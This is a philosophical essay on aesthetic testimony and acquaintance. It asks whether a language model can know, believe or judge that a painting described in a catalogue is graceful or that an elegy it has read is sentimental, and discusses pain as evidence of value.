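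Property-acquaintance is the more damaging requirement for a text-only model, because the model has never seen anything graceful. Robson argued that a person can get some idea of the way a thing is beautiful without perceiving it, for instance by learning that it is a requiem and not a lullaby. Sauchelli replies that this helps only someone who has heard requiems and lullabies. He compares a person who has never experienced elegance with Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows the facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Such a person can repeat the sentence that a thing is elegant, but lacks the part of the concept that only experience supplies.

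The argument depends on the claim that concepts such as elegance have a part of this kind. Anyone who agrees with Chalmers that a being without senses can get its concepts from inference will resist it. Sauchelli also argues, more practically, that people would rightly trust a critic of horror films less if they learned that he had never felt the emotions characteristic of them. That is a sensible starting point, but a long run of good judgements about new films could presumably restore some of the trust.

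The elegy is harder to place because it is unclear whether the model experiences the poem. The model has the work itself rather than a surrogate, and text is the right format for judging whether a poem is sentimental. Hopkins observes that "experience" cannot mean perceptual experience for literature, since a person might compose a poem in her head and enjoy it later in recollection, but he does not say what it does mean. Sauchelli describes first-hand experience as experience that a person does not infer or derive from others' testimony, and a model that reads the elegy need not rely on anyone's testimony about it. But this description separates one kind of experience from another without settling what counts as experience, so the principle is least definite in the case where a language model has the best access to the work.

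### Conceptual art and translation

Works of conceptual art look like counterexamples to the principle. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a urinal that he presented as a work of art, and a reader can learn what he did, and perhaps appreciate it, without seeing the urinal. Louise Hanson argues from such works that people can judge artistic value from a description. Sauchelli replies that many of these judgements are artistic rather than aesthetic. Anybody can learn from a book that *Fountain* is a seminal work, and defenders of the principle can accept this. He also argues that if some conceptual works are ideas, a good paraphrase of the idea is a surrogate for the work, so whoever reads it is acquainted with the work. The original urinal has been missing for a century, and he finds it plausible that its replacements are versions of the same work.

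Hanson denies that a description can be a surrogate, because it does not look or sound like the thing it describes. Sauchelli points to translations. The German text of Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice* very probably has qualities that no English version reproduces, but they share many qualities that are more general, and nobody denies that English readers are entitled to judge the book. Focosi objects that aesthetic qualities emerge from a unique combination of elements, which a verbal reformulation loses. His objection is strongest for very specific qualities and weaker for a quality like sentimentality.

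Neither case helps the model judge the landscape. It could learn from the catalogue that the painting was the artist's last, or that it influenced others, and use that to judge its importance. But the painting isn't an idea, and no paragraph can stand in for it as the English *Death in Venice* stands in for the German. The model is better placed to judge the elegy than Mann's English readers are to judge his novella, because it has the original words. Even if it had only a translation, it would still have the command to weep in the last stanza, and so most of the case for calling the poem sentimental. It could judge the poem's music much less reliably from a translation.

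### Pictures and mental images

People learn about beauty from images as well as by looking for themselves and hearing others talk. Lopes thinks that philosophers have neglected images, although people use them constantly, in travel guides, clothing catalogues and art books. Psychologists also rely on them, and Lopes cites a review of eight studies which found that ratings of scenery from photographs resembled those given by other observers on the spot. If people can pass on aesthetic judgements in pictures but not in words, the Acquaintance Principle cannot just be a way of saying that testimony is weak.

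A speaker can call the Nakasen-do, an old highway in Japan, beautiful without saying anything else about it, but a picture can show the road's beauty only by showing the twists and turns that seem to make it beautiful. Lopes calls this inseparable content. A representation R represents a thing x as having an aesthetic feature F inseparably from a non-aesthetic feature B if and only if R represents x as F by, and only by, representing x as B. Seeing also has inseparable content, but describing does not. A writer can state that a line fits the equation y(x² + a²) = a³, which may be the very feature that makes the line graceful, without describing it as graceful. The viewer need not be right about which features are responsible. From across the room, Seurat's *Bathers at Asnières* looks calm and dreamy because its colours seem flat and uniform, but up close they turn out to be dots of fairly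 saturated colour.

For Lopes, an aesthetic judgement has inseparable content, whereas an *aesthetic belief* represents the aesthetic feature on its own. A critic preparing people to look at a picture should speak from judgement, but someone deciding which Italian towns to visit needs only beliefs, which can come from testimony.

On this account a text-only model could have aesthetic beliefs about the landscape and be useful to a traveller, but it could not judge the painting, even if the cataloguer supplied an equation for the far bank. A multimodal model with a photograph might judge it, if it represented the grace by representing the line. If it merely attached the word "graceful" to pictures by that painter, the content would be separable, and the model would have only a belief. The elegy also fits the account, in a way Lopes does not discuss, because quotation seems to work like depiction.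 A reader can call the poem sentimental without quoting any of it, but can display its sentimentality only by quoting the lines that make it sentimental. A model that receives all sixteen lines therefore has the sort of access to the poem that a picture gives to a road.

Descriptions may do more for human readers than this contrast allows. Nanay (2025), in *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, describes a square monochrome canvas by Malevich, 105 centimetres on each side, and gives the exact shade of black as a computer colour code. A reader can form some experience of the painting from this description and judge it on that basis. Earlier writers had said that the reader imagines the painting, but imagining is deliberate, so it can seem that people get out of it only what they put in. Nanay appeals instead to mental imagery, which he defines as perceptual representation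 that sensory input does not directly trigger. Such imagery often arises unbidden and can surprise people. Someone picturing how much paper will wrap a chocolate box, for example, may realise that she needs more than she had assumed. He cites brain-imaging work to show that hearing a description always triggers mental imagery, though not always conscious imagery. His revised principle requires a person either to perceive the thing or to have mental imagery of it.

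An image can surprise someone and still be inaccurate. A person wrapping a present can check their image by holding the paper against the box, but a reader of the catalogue has nothing to check theirs against. They will imagine some grey river with some graceful bank, quite possibly a better or worse one than the painter's. Malevich's square is a favourable example because a few words are enough to determine how it looks. A text-only model cannot form even an uncheckable image, because it has never processed sensory input and so has no perceptual representations for the catalogue to evoke. A model that also handles images may have something closer to imagery, though it would take an argument to show that it amounts to imagery. For the elegy, imagery matters mainly to the sound. Human readers often seem to hear verse as they read it silently, and a verdict on the rhythm may rest on that.

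### "It is beautiful, but I have never seen it"

The way people talk provides another kind of evidence. Franzén (2018), in *Aesthetic Evaluation and First-Hand Experience*, discusses sentences such as "St Mark's basilica is incredibly beautiful, but I've never seen it", which sound wrong even though "Barack Obama's car is black, but I haven't seen it" sounds fine. Hearers evidently infer from a plain aesthetic statement that the speaker has experienced the thing, and linguists and philosophers call this the acquaintance inference.

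The implication that a speaker has firsthand experience differs from both an ordinary hint and a presupposition. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have to work" hints that she is not coming, but she can cancel the hint by adding that she will come anyway. When the speaker in the basilica example tries to cancel the implication, the result is nonsense. A presupposition remains even in an "if" clause, so "If Julia has quit smoking, no one in our group smokes anymore" still implies that Julia used to smoke. The implication of firsthand experience disappears there, since "If the lobster rolls are tasty, we should eat there" does not imply that anyone has tried them.

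In 2014, Dilip Ninan offered an explanation of why it sounds odd to call lobster rolls tasty while admitting to never having tried them. He argued that a speaker should assert only what she knows, and that normally nobody knows whether a food is tasty without having tasted it. The speaker is therefore admitting that she does not know what she has just asserted. Franzén objects that people can say "I am certain that the lobster rolls are tasty, but I haven't tasted them" without sounding odd. If tasting were necessary for knowledge, this certainty should sound unreasonable.

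His own explanation is expressivist. An assertion expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention, and each is insincere if the speaker lacks that state. He argues that an aesthetic statement expresses a feeling, such as loving a novel or liking a taste, and nobody can like the taste of a thing without having tasted it. This explains Mary Mothersill's observation that when someone praises a film he turns out not to have seen, people feel as if he had lied to them. The speaker who says that she is certain about the lobster rolls isn't being insincere, because she reports a belief and expresses no liking.

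In *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, Ninan (2024) now rejects the explanation from knowledge too. Suppose a guest at a dessert table says that either the crème caramel or the panna cotta is delicious, but that he could not tell them apart. Hearers will infer that he tasted one of them. A rule about what it takes to know that a particular dessert is delicious does not explain this inference, because he knows only that one or the other is. Ninan prefers a "lightweight" expressivism. He keeps a fairly standard account of what "delicious" means, so the word means the same in "if the crème caramel was delicious, Bina will be pleased" as it does in a simple assertion. He treats expressing liking as part of what a speaker does in asserting a sentence.

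Suppose a language model says of a restaurant's crème caramel, "It is delicious." If Ninan's earlier account is right, the model has asserted something it does not know. If an expressivist account is right, the model is being insincere, because it has expressed a liking that, so far as anyone can tell, it doesn't have. It would still be insincere however accurate it was about what diners enjoy. On Franzén's view, the model could properly say "I am sure it is delicious", as long as it has beliefs.

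A language model's use of "delicious" can be interpreted more charitably. Someone who says that Sue's holiday is going well because "the seafood is delicious" means that Sue finds it delicious, and hearers infer only that Sue has eaten some. Ninan calls this an exocentric use, as opposed to the autocentric use, in which speakers go by their own tastes. Users who know that a language model cannot taste will probably take its "delicious" exocentrically, as a statement about the people who have eaten the dish. This interpretation works for a restaurant's crème caramel, but not for a recipe that the model has just made up, because nobody has tasted it. In that case the model should say that the dish *might* or *should* be delicious.

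The two explanations differ more clearly in the case of the elegy. Someone who calls a book moving must have read at least part of it, and the model has read the whole poem. If the judgement required only knowledge, and reading were enough for that knowledge, the model could properly say "this is sentimental", but an expressivist will still ask whether the poem put the model off.

None of this settles the dispute over testimony. Optimists mostly concede that second-hand aesthetic *assertions* are wrong but deny that second-hand *beliefs* are, and the sentences about certainty support them. The inference also arises with non-evaluative sentences. Ninan notes that "the soup tastes like it contains saffron" implies that the speaker has tasted the soup.

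### Judging by one's own effort

In a 2020 paper, C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason for resisting deference that has little to do with knowledge. He thinks people should form aesthetic judgements using their own faculties because, in aesthetic practice, they value forming judgements more than getting them right. He compares deferring to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon.

Nguyen asks people to try to grasp the grounds of their beliefs for themselves, which is different from requiring acquaintance. A visitor who stands in front of the landscape for ten minutes and accepts whatever the audio guide tells her is acquainted with the painting but has made no judgement of her own. Cavedon-Taylor's cellist, who works out from an unfamiliar score that the piece is sombre, has made the effort without hearing the music. Nguyen's demand also differs from Hopkins's requirement that a person grasp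 the grounds of her belief, because an honest attempt to grasp them can fail.

A model that repeats the cataloguer's "graceful" adopts a judgement without engaging with the object for itself. With the elegy, it can at least go through the lines and work out what is wrong with them. But Nguyen demands this engagement because people's aesthetic lives go better when they engage with things for themselves, and it is doubtful that a language model has an aesthetic life. The demand applies more clearly to the user, who gives up some of that engagement by asking for a verdict, even a correct one.

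How much a user gives up by deferring to another's judgement depends on what she does next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that if long engagement with a work is the real good, judging for oneself is only a means to it, and deferring need not cut the engagement short. A user who hears that a poem's last stanza is sentimental can reread it to see whether she agrees.

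## What it takes to possess an aesthetic reason, 2015 to the present

If the user rereads the last stanza and comes to agree with the model, she can dislike the stanza for being sentimental, which she could not do on the basis of the model's output alone. The dispute over testimony was mostly about whether someone can know that a thing is beautiful from being told so. Since 2015 several philosophers have asked further questions, such as whether that person can reasonably admire the thing, and whether what makes it beautiful could be her reason for admiring it. Knowing that a reason exists is not the same as possessing it. Similarly, someone may know that a locked drawer contains a will in her favour, but she cannot be grateful for the house it leaves her until she knows what the will says.

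### Whiting on admiring a painting unseen

Whiting (2015), in *The Glass is Half Empty*, considers what an aesthetic belief can support rather than what it rests on. Beliefs cause feelings and desires, and also make them reasonable or unreasonable. Whiting compares three people who rely on pure testimony, which he calls bare. A neighbour tells Stanley there is a rabid dog behind a door, and Stanley is afraid to open it. Hayley hears by phone that Kelly ran a marathon in under three hours, and admires her. A friend tells Harry that Rembrandt's *Abraham's Sacrifice* is good, and Harry admires the painting.

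Stanley's fear and Hayley's admiration seem reasonable, but Harry's admiration does not. To strengthen this intuition, Whiting imagines questioning Harry, who answers that he admires the painting because it is good, that he thinks it is good because his friend said so, and that he has no idea what is good about it. Gallery visitors often can't put a picture's merits into words either, but unlike Harry, they can at least say "You just have to see it!"

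Whiting concludes that pessimism is true and that testimony of this kind cannot give aesthetic knowledge. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A belief makes a further attitude rational only if the belief is itself rational, the attitude fits it, and the person has no other beliefs that defeat the attitude.
2. Beliefs that people take from bare testimony about ordinary matters often do make attitudes rational, as Hayley's does.
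3. Harry's belief that the painting is good does not make his admiration rational.
4. Admiration fits the belief that a painting is good, and Harry has no other beliefs that defeat it.
5. The best explanation is that Harry's belief is not itself rational.
6. Knowledge requires rational belief, so Harry does not know that the painting is good.
7. There is nothing special about Harry or his Rembrandt, so bare testimony never gives aesthetic knowledge.

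Since this is an inference to the best explanation, Whiting must rule out rival explanations. One is that people need first-hand experience of a thing to admire it, but not to believe that it is good. He answers that Stanley has not seen the dog and Hayley did not watch the race. If paintings are an exception, and nobody can reasonably admire one unseen, he would expect the same to hold for believing that it is good. Another possible explanation is that admiration requires certainty. High stakes can require certainty, as when a mother with an hour to collect a ransom should phone the bank to check that it is open even if she knows that it is, but hardly anything depends on whether Harry admires a Rembrandt.

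Malcolm Budd holds that nobody *can* like the gracefulness of a work they are unacquainted with. If he is right, Harry cannot admire the painting, so there is no question of whether his admiration is rational. Whiting replies that Harry's friend could tell him that the painting is good in a particular way. Harry could then admire it for being good in that way, whatever it is, though it would be silly of him.

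It would also be strange to call people irrational for going to see films on recommendation. Whiting thinks that these people act on other beliefs, such as the belief that a film is probably good or that a magazine's critics like it. He points out that people tend to say they want to see a film "because it's supposed to be good". He also doubts that a belief could support a desire without supporting a feeling, because people do not sort their beliefs that way when they reason. It would be odd for Stanley to consider the dog when deciding whether to open the door but ignore it when wondering whether his fear had any basis.

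The argument looks weakest at the end of the paper, where Whiting sketches why bare testimony might fail. He borrows from T. M. Scanlon the idea that calling a thing valuable means saying it has *other* properties that provide reasons. On this view, Harry believes only that there is some reason to admire the painting. Whiting also borrows Derek Parfit's idea that a belief makes a response rational if its truth would give the person a reason for that response. The truth of Harry's belief would not on its own give him a reason to admire the painting. But then his belief could be perfectly rational and still fail to support admiration, simply because it leaves out what there is to admire.

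Whiting closes this gap with the principle that anyone who is at least somewhat rational in believing that a reason for an attitude exists would also be at least somewhat rational in holding the attitude. This principle is doubtful. Suppose a reliable friend rings to say that there is something in the morning's post to be proud of, and then the line goes dead. It is reasonable to believe the friend, but it would be strange to feel proud before opening the envelope. Whiting says that his argument does not depend on this explanation of it. Even so, anyone who rejects the principle has another account of what is wrong with Harry's admiration, and the argument works only if there is no other account.

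Whiting's standard is easy to apply to the river landscape, though he is not writing about machines. If "graceful" means having certain descriptive features and being good for having them, the cataloguer who uses the word conveys more than that the painting is good, and the testimony isn't quite bare. Whiting is not convinced that this helps, since a person who hears that a film is shocking is hardly in a position to be shocked by it. He does allow that someone might come to know that a painting is good from a fuller description of what makes it good, although speakers may be able to convey some features only by pointing at them. The catalogue's mention of thin paint and a grey palette is not such a description, because, as Sibley's argument about delicacy suggests, it would fit an insipid picture equally well. By Whiting's standard, a model would be irrational to believe that the landscape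 is graceful on the cataloguer's word, but it could still reasonably believe that the landscape is *probably* graceful.

### Lord on deference and direct access

Errol Lord replied to Whiting in "On the Rational Power of Aesthetic Testimony" (2016) and returned to the subject in "How to Learn about Aesthetics and Morality through Acquaintance and Deference" (2018). In *Knowing the Normative World*, a book on how people learn aesthetic and ethical facts, he describes himself as a moderate optimist. He thinks that "there is no general requirement not to defer", but that deferring always leaves something out because it "doesn't provide direct access and thus doesn't enable appreciative knowledge".

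He gives appreciative knowledge this name because it enables a person to appreciate the facts in a fitting way, and he thinks such appreciation is crucial to "a fully fitting reaction to the normative world". Applied to Harry, this suggests the sort of explanation that Whiting had to rule out. Harry may well know that the Rembrandt is good, but his knowledge is not of the kind that supports admiration. (*My Delicate Taste*, a more recent defence of optimism, also grants that the pessimist's intuitions have a pull that optimists must account for.)

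Whiting could ask why admiration should need a special kind of knowledge when Stanley's fear does not. Lord's general theory of rationality, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), suggests an answer. Lord argues that rationality is "a matter of correctly responding to the reasons you possess". Many philosophers of ethics instead equate it with coherence, such as intending the means to one's ends, which Lord argues is not enough. A member of the hiring committee who knew about the candidate's evenings with her juniors, but still voted for her because of the letterhead, would possess a reason without responding to it.

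Lord holds that reasons favour reactions, which include feelings and actions as well as beliefs. Something a person possesses may be a reason for one reaction but not for another. Hayley possesses the fact that Kelly ran a marathon in under three hours, which is a reason to admire Kelly. Harry possesses his friend's word, which is a good reason to believe that the painting is good, but he does not possess what makes the painting merit admiration. If this is right, we don't need a special rule that feelings require first-hand experience, because the cases differ only in that a phone call can convey a marathon time but not what makes a Rembrandt admirable.

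The same gap affects action. Merely hearing that the landscape is graceful is enough for a collector to decide to go and see it, but a restorer who has only heard this knows that she ought to preserve its grace without knowing which brushstrokes to leave alone.

In *Aestheticizing Epistemology*, Lord explains how possessed reasons bear on belief by distinguishing two standards. The objective standard, on the most popular view, is truth. The subjective standard depends on the believer's position, and a belief meets it if the believer possesses sufficient reasons for it. Someone who knows that a pot contains fifty red balls and fifty black ones should suspend judgement about whether the next ball drawn will be red. A model that had the catalogue's measurements and pigments but not the word "graceful" would be in much the same position about the landscape's grace.

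Lord treats inference, at least in many of its forms, like deference. People who infer an aesthetic fact can know it but still lack direct access to it. Cavedon-Taylor's cellist, who concludes from a score that a piece is sombre, might know that it is, but she is not yet in a position to respond to its sombreness. So a model that worked out the landscape's grace from the catalogue's other details would be no closer to appreciative knowledge than one that copied the word.

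Lord's main claim about direct access is that people perceive normative facts with the ordinary senses, above all vision. A text-only model cannot see, so it cannot perceive the line of the far bank. But the book also covers intuition, sentiment, deliberation and imagination, so Lord's account may allow such a model direct access to a poem.

Some of Lord's recent work emphasizes perception less and interpretation more. Lord (2025), in *To Know Beauty Exactly*, contrasts two rules of baseball. Whether a ball is foul depends on where it lands, which can be physically measured. Whether a bunt (a soft tap of the ball) is a sacrifice depends on whether the batter meant to give up his own chance of a hit so that a teammate could advance. The scorekeeper can't measure his intention, so she has to work it out from the score, the inning and the sort of player he is. There is still a fact of the matter,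 and she can get it wrong.

Lord thinks beauty is like the sacrifice. Everyone can agree about the colours and the kinds of fruit in Caravaggio's *Basket of Fruit*, but it takes interpretation to say why anyone should paint a basket of fruit. He says that pleasure and perception are relevant but not the foundation of aesthetic engagement, which continues over time and aims at understanding.

The last stanza of the elegy needs the same kind of attention. Its command to weep for a dog may be a lapse into sentimentality or a joke about elegies that tell their readers to weep. The stanza looks the same either way, so a reader has to decide from the other lines, and a model can at least attempt this.

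But Lord also says that such interpretation is driven by what he calls, following Plato, eros, a passionate love that seeks to understand its object. Proust's narrator sees the steeples of Martinville from a moving carriage and presumably learns at once that they are beautiful in relation to each other. He is not satisfied, because he feels that the scene is concealing something more. A model that judged the elegy and had no desire to understand it further would lack eros, even if its verdict were correct.

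### Gorodeisky and Marcus on reasons for feeling

Lord holds that direct access puts a person in a position to appreciate a thing. In *Aesthetic Rationality*, Gorodeisky and Marcus go further and hold that aesthetic judgement *is* appreciation.

They begin with what people want to know when they ask "why?". When someone says that the cat is on the mat, people who ask why want evidence, and she can answer that she sees him or has it on excellent authority. When she says that she is marching on Washington, they want to know what there is to be said for marching, so it would not help to reply that the Washington Monument is coming into view. When she says that *North by Northwest* is excellent, they want to know what she likes about it. That the critic Manohla Dargis thinks it excellent may be good evidence, but it does not answer the question. In each case a good answer gives the basis of the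 belief, action or liking and a normative reason for it at the same time.

Gorodeisky and Marcus conclude that aesthetic reasons are reasons for feeling a certain way, and that responding to such a reason means feeling something. A viewer who responds to the reasons for liking *North by Northwest* likes its acting and direction, and likes the whole film because of them. The parts need not be good in isolation, and impressive parts can still ruin a film, as the method acting of an Elia Kazan drama would ruin a Hitchcock comedy thriller.

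When a person likes something aesthetically, it strikes her as deserving to be liked by everyone who engages with it properly. By contrast, she may enjoy sleet in her eyes because it reminds her of happy days in Pittsburgh, without supposing that anyone who hates sleet is mistaken. Aesthetic liking also doesn't depend on the object's usefulness for something else, as liking the design of a mop might. The feeling need not be pleasant in the usual sense, since people appreciate harrowing films. A negative verdict works the same way, with dislike in place of liking.

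Their main argument for this view is that it solves a puzzle they take from Kant, which his example of the much-praised building illustrates. If other people's opinions are good enough to make someone doubt her taste, it would seem that enough of them ought to be good enough to change her mind. (In the introduction to a group of papers on evidence about one's own judgement, Whiting (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence in Aesthetics*, also suggests that such evidence may reveal tensions among the accepted ideals of aesthetic judgement.)

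Gorodeisky and Marcus answer by distinguishing aesthetic judgement from aesthetic belief. Testimony can justify the belief that the building is beautiful, but it cannot provide the feeling. Belief and feeling can still conflict. An airline passenger in severe turbulence may scream that everyone is going to die, even though he knows turbulence can't bring the plane down. Similarly, someone unmoved by *The Sacrifice* may hear that the critics he most respects love it, come to believe he is failing to enjoy what he should, and watch it again.

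Lopes drew a related distinction between judgement and belief, but his depends on how each represents a thing, while this one depends on feeling. Hopkins objects that distinctions of this kind amount to "tinkering with the phenomenon". He argues that if a person may believe on testimony that a film is beautiful, then she may in effect change her mind on testimony after all.

Gorodeisky and Marcus reply with an example about critics' and readers' lists of the year's ten best films. One person lists *Timbuktu* without having seen it, because of its score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Another chooses by throwing darts at the cinema listings. A third sincerely believes that the horror film *The Human Centipede* is the pinnacle of cinema. Someone compiling a joint list could throw out the first two ballots but would have to count the third, however reluctantly. Pessimists say that a second-hand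 aesthetic belief breaks a rule, which would make the Rotten Tomatoes ballot bad. Gorodeisky and Marcus think it is void because it expresses no aesthetic judgement.

The example is persuasive about ballots, but the players have agreed to report their own experience of the films, and perhaps that alone disqualifies a borrowed list. Gorodeisky and Marcus reply that the game is only a more regimented form of ordinary talk about art, in which people also dismiss someone who argues about a film for an hour and then admits he has not seen it. That seems right about arguments between friends, but less so about a poet who wants an editor to tell her whether her elegy works. She would probably be content with a well-founded aesthetic belief, and might not care whether the editor felt anything while reading the poem.

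Some also suspect that the dispute is only about what "aesthetic judgement" means. Aaron Meskin agrees that appreciating a work requires experiencing it, and denies only that judging it does. Gorodeisky and Marcus answer that "aesthetic judgement" refers to whatever state of mind people express when they call a film excellent in a critical discussion, and that calling this state a feeling is a substantive claim.

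On their view, a model cannot make an aesthetic judgement of the landscape from the catalogue, but it could hold an aesthetic belief about the painting, if it can hold beliefs at all. They note that English speakers commonly mark such beliefs with words like "must" or "surely". A model could likewise write that the painting must be graceful, since the cataloguer says it is.

### Hills on understanding

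Alison Hills, who devised the example of Evelyn and *Citizen Kane*, emphasises understanding instead of feeling. A person with aesthetic understanding can judge from the work itself that it is good, and can explain why. Evelyn, who takes the editor's word, may have a true belief, but she can do neither.

If the editor added a reason, say that the film keeps near and distant figures in focus together, it would help Evelyn only a little. She could repeat the reason without being able to say what the technique does for any particular scene, or whether it would be a merit in another film. She lacks an ability, and people do not usually acquire abilities by hearing a sentence. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* gives a related explanation. Understanding why a thing is aesthetically valuable requires using aesthetic concepts, and some of these are so fine-grained that certain forms of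 testimony cannot convey them.

Good criticism seems to teach people about works, which is a problem for the view that aesthetic knowledge comes only from an immediate response. As *Aesthetic Knowledge* presents the problem, readers seem to learn from a critic's text by reflecting on it, so what they learn cannot come from an immediate response to the work. This is less of a problem for philosophers who take understanding to be the aim, since someone else's explanation can help a person understand.

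A model with only the catalogue could explain how a thin line can be graceful, but not how this one is, because it has no information about what this line does. With the elegy, it can quote the command to weep and point out that nothing earlier in the poem justifies it.

A critic's explanation is usually some evidence that she could also judge the next poem. Language models produce explanations readily, but a model may have learned what people say about sentimental elegies without being able to tell which elegies are sentimental. The model would give a better sign of understanding if it changed its verdict on an elegy when the poet added two stanzas that gave a reader cause for grief and left the ending unchanged.

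### A reader of the elegy that feels nothing

Suppose a model has all sixteen lines of the elegy but no feelings. (Whether models have some counterpart of feeling is a separate question.) The four accounts set different standards, so a model may meet one and not another. The entries below apply these accounts to the model and assume that it can at least hold beliefs.

| What the judge needs | Landscape, from the catalogue | Elegy, read without feeling |
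|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, even at second hand (Lord) | Possible | Possible |
| A belief that could make admiration or dislike rational (Whiting) | Not possible | Possible |
| The ability to reach and explain the judgement (Hills) | Not possible | Possible |
| Appreciative knowledge (Lord) | Not possible | Doubtful |
| Appreciation or its negative counterpart (Gorodeisky and Marcus) | Not possible | Not possible |

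Whiting's standard is surprisingly lenient about the elegy, because it depends on what a belief could support. The belief that the poem is sentimental, together with beliefs about the lines that make it so, could make dislike rational in anyone capable of dislike. Whiting does not say that the believer must be capable of dislike.

It is harder to say whether a model could have what Lord calls appreciative knowledge, because he defines it by what it enables. If a model can never appreciate or dislike anything, one could say that it has the knowledge but cannot use it, or that it lacks the knowledge. Either way, its reaction to the poem would not be fully fitting.

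Gorodeisky and Marcus exclude the model, but in a footnote they allow for something close to what it might do. A person may register that a feature contributes to a work's aesthetic worth without taking pleasure in it. They count this as a response to an aesthetic reason, though not an aesthetic response.

People also sometimes judge a work without feeling anything. A competition judge reading her three-hundredth elegy of the week may feel nothing and still see exactly what is wrong with the last stanza. According to Gorodeisky and Marcus, she has only an aesthetic belief, like the person who copied the Rotten Tomatoes score. That classification seems odd, because she got her belief from the poem and could defend it line by line. They could reply that she is relying on a taste she formed when elegies still moved her. A model without feelings has no such past and would be relying on what other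 readers wrote about being moved.

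## Acquaintance as knowledge of value, in things and in people

Elegies once moved the competition judge, and it is natural to think that this taught her something a model could not learn by reading that elegies move people. *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value* (Atiq, 2021) defends a general claim that would explain why, namely that direct awareness of a sensible quality, such as the redness of an apple or the pain of a headache, is itself knowledge. This awareness may also lead a person to know truths, such as that her head hurts, but it would count as knowledge even without them.

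The claim is unorthodox. Duncan (2021) observes in *Suppose We Know Things* that philosophers typically treat all knowledge as knowledge of propositions, which can be true or false, although recent textbooks often list knowledge of things as a separate kind. Atiq means that this awareness is worth having for its own sake to anyone who wants to understand the world, as a justified true belief is. He is not much concerned with how people use the verb "know".

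He calls the main alternative propositionalism. Propositionalists can agree that nobody knows what redness is like without having seen it, but they say that seeing it teaches a person a truth, "this is what redness is like". On either view, training on text alone does not give a model this knowledge of redness.

Atiq supports his view with the rest of Jackson's story about Mary, in which she leaves her black-and-white room and sees red for the first time. Most people agree that she learns something. Atiq adds that she loses some of it when she returns to the room, even though she keeps her new beliefs, could still recognise red, and may have a name for the shade. People do not usually lose beliefs or skills by looking away. A propositionalist might answer that Mary's new belief is justified only while she is looking, so Atiq imagines an operation that splits her mind in two. The left half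 keeps the belief and knows that the belief rests on what the right half is currently seeing, but sees no red itself. Its belief is as well justified as before, yet the left half seems to have lost something.

That is persuasive that something is lost, but less persuasive that it is knowledge, since a person can lose something by getting out of a warm bath without losing knowledge. Chalmers raised a similar doubt about another of the paper's examples, an imaginary Eden whose inhabitants directly perceive everything there is. He agreed that their position would be attractive to anyone who wants to understand the world, but questioned whether "knowledge" is the right word for what makes it attractive.

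### Pain as evidence

What a person knows usually serves as evidence for other things. Someone who knows from Sarah that Sam committed a hit-and-run can infer that Sam drives a car. If acquaintance is knowledge, its objects should be able to serve as evidence too, even though a pain or a colour is not a proposition. Atiq's main example is the belief that pain is bad. A person with a headache has excellent evidence for this belief, and can reason directly from the headache to the conclusion that it would be good to get painkillers. He claims her evidence is the pain itself, not any fact about it.

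If what a person learns from being in pain were a fact, she should be able to say which one. If someone asks how she knows that a shirt is green, she can answer that she sees it is, and people accept this as a justification. If someone asks how she knows that pain is bad, "I feel that pain is bad" sounds more like an admission that she can't defend her opinion. Psychologists speak of moral dumbfounding when people hold firmly to an evaluation they cannot justify. Atiq takes the difficulty as a sign that people have evidence they cannot put into words. He thinks this also fits the experience of pain, because the sufferer attends to the pain rather than to a proposition about it.

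The experiments on dumbfounding give this only limited support. They concern conduct that people condemn although it does no obvious harm, and Atiq says he knows of none about the belief that pain is bad. Asked why pain is bad, most people would probably say that it hurts. Atiq could reply that this only refers back to the feeling and would not help someone who had never felt pain to understand, which seems right. But people also struggle to say why a thing is identical to itself, and nobody supposes that they have inexpressible evidence for it. Perhaps the belief that pain is bad is equally basic and does not rest on evidence.

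A medical student who has never been able to feel pain, and has only read about it, can learn that it usually accompanies injury, that people and animals pull away from it, that it ruins sleep and concentration, and that almost everyone who has felt it calls it bad. She can soundly infer that a groaning patient needs painkillers, that kidney stones are generally worse than a stubbed toe, and that it is wrong to hurt people for fun. On a ward, she might reason about pain better than some colleagues who have felt it often.

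She cannot infer any of this from pain. All her evidence concerns how others react to it, and she could learn from the same sort of evidence that some people dread the number thirteen. She could work out that the two cases differ, since education can cure people of dreading thirteen but does not cure anyone of minding toothache. She might conclude that something about pain deserves the reaction, but she would not know what it was.

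If she then felt pain for the first time, she would presumably find out. Kahane (2010) argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* that such a person gains new normative knowledge. Atiq and Duncan likewise hold in *I Feel Your Pain* that acquaintance with a pain reveals that it is "no good". The student already knew that pain was bad, so she must gain something else, perhaps an understanding of why it is bad.

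How much the student was missing depends on what makes pain bad. Some patients who had lobotomies for severe pain said afterwards that they still felt the pain but were indifferent to it. If pain is bad only because people dislike it, the student was missing little, because she could read that they dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, rejects this view, arguing that even if pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, the badness may still be due to how it feels. Atiq's argument needs a claim like this to be true. He can also say that a sufferer is acquainted with her own felt dislike of the pain, and that the patients had lost this part of the evidence.

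Few people are in pain when they consider whether pain is bad. Atiq says that the belief that pain is bad remains well supported after the pain has gone, though the evidence was better while it lasted. So people usually judge pain without being acquainted with it at the time, but unlike the student, they remember it. As far as anyone knows, a text-only model has only writing to go on, whereas the student has felt nausea, grief and boredom and can guess that pain resembles them in some ways.

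It is unclear how far the argument extends beyond pain. Atiq limits it to basic beliefs about value and allows that people can support other beliefs by citing facts. The deliciousness of a crème caramel seems fairly similar to pain, since people who defend it soon run out of things to say. They can say more about the grace of the river landscape, but they usually end by telling others to look. Someone who finds the elegy sentimental can quote the last stanza, in which case her evidence consists largely of words that the model also has.

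### If the objectors are right

Timothy Williamson argues that a person's evidence is whatever she knows, and that it always consists of propositions. One of his reasons is that formal models of how people should revise their beliefs take only propositions as input. Atiq accepts that what people know is their evidence, but thinks the models leave some beliefs out. He adds that rules of inference help justify conclusions without being propositions. If each rule were a further premise, every argument would need another rule to connect that premise to the rest, and so on forever.

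If Williamson is right, a model's evidence that pain is bad need not be defective just because it came as text, since sentences express propositions. But the model may still be unable to have all the evidence a sufferer has. "This is what pain is like" may also express a proposition, and the medical student cannot learn which one by rereading the sentence.

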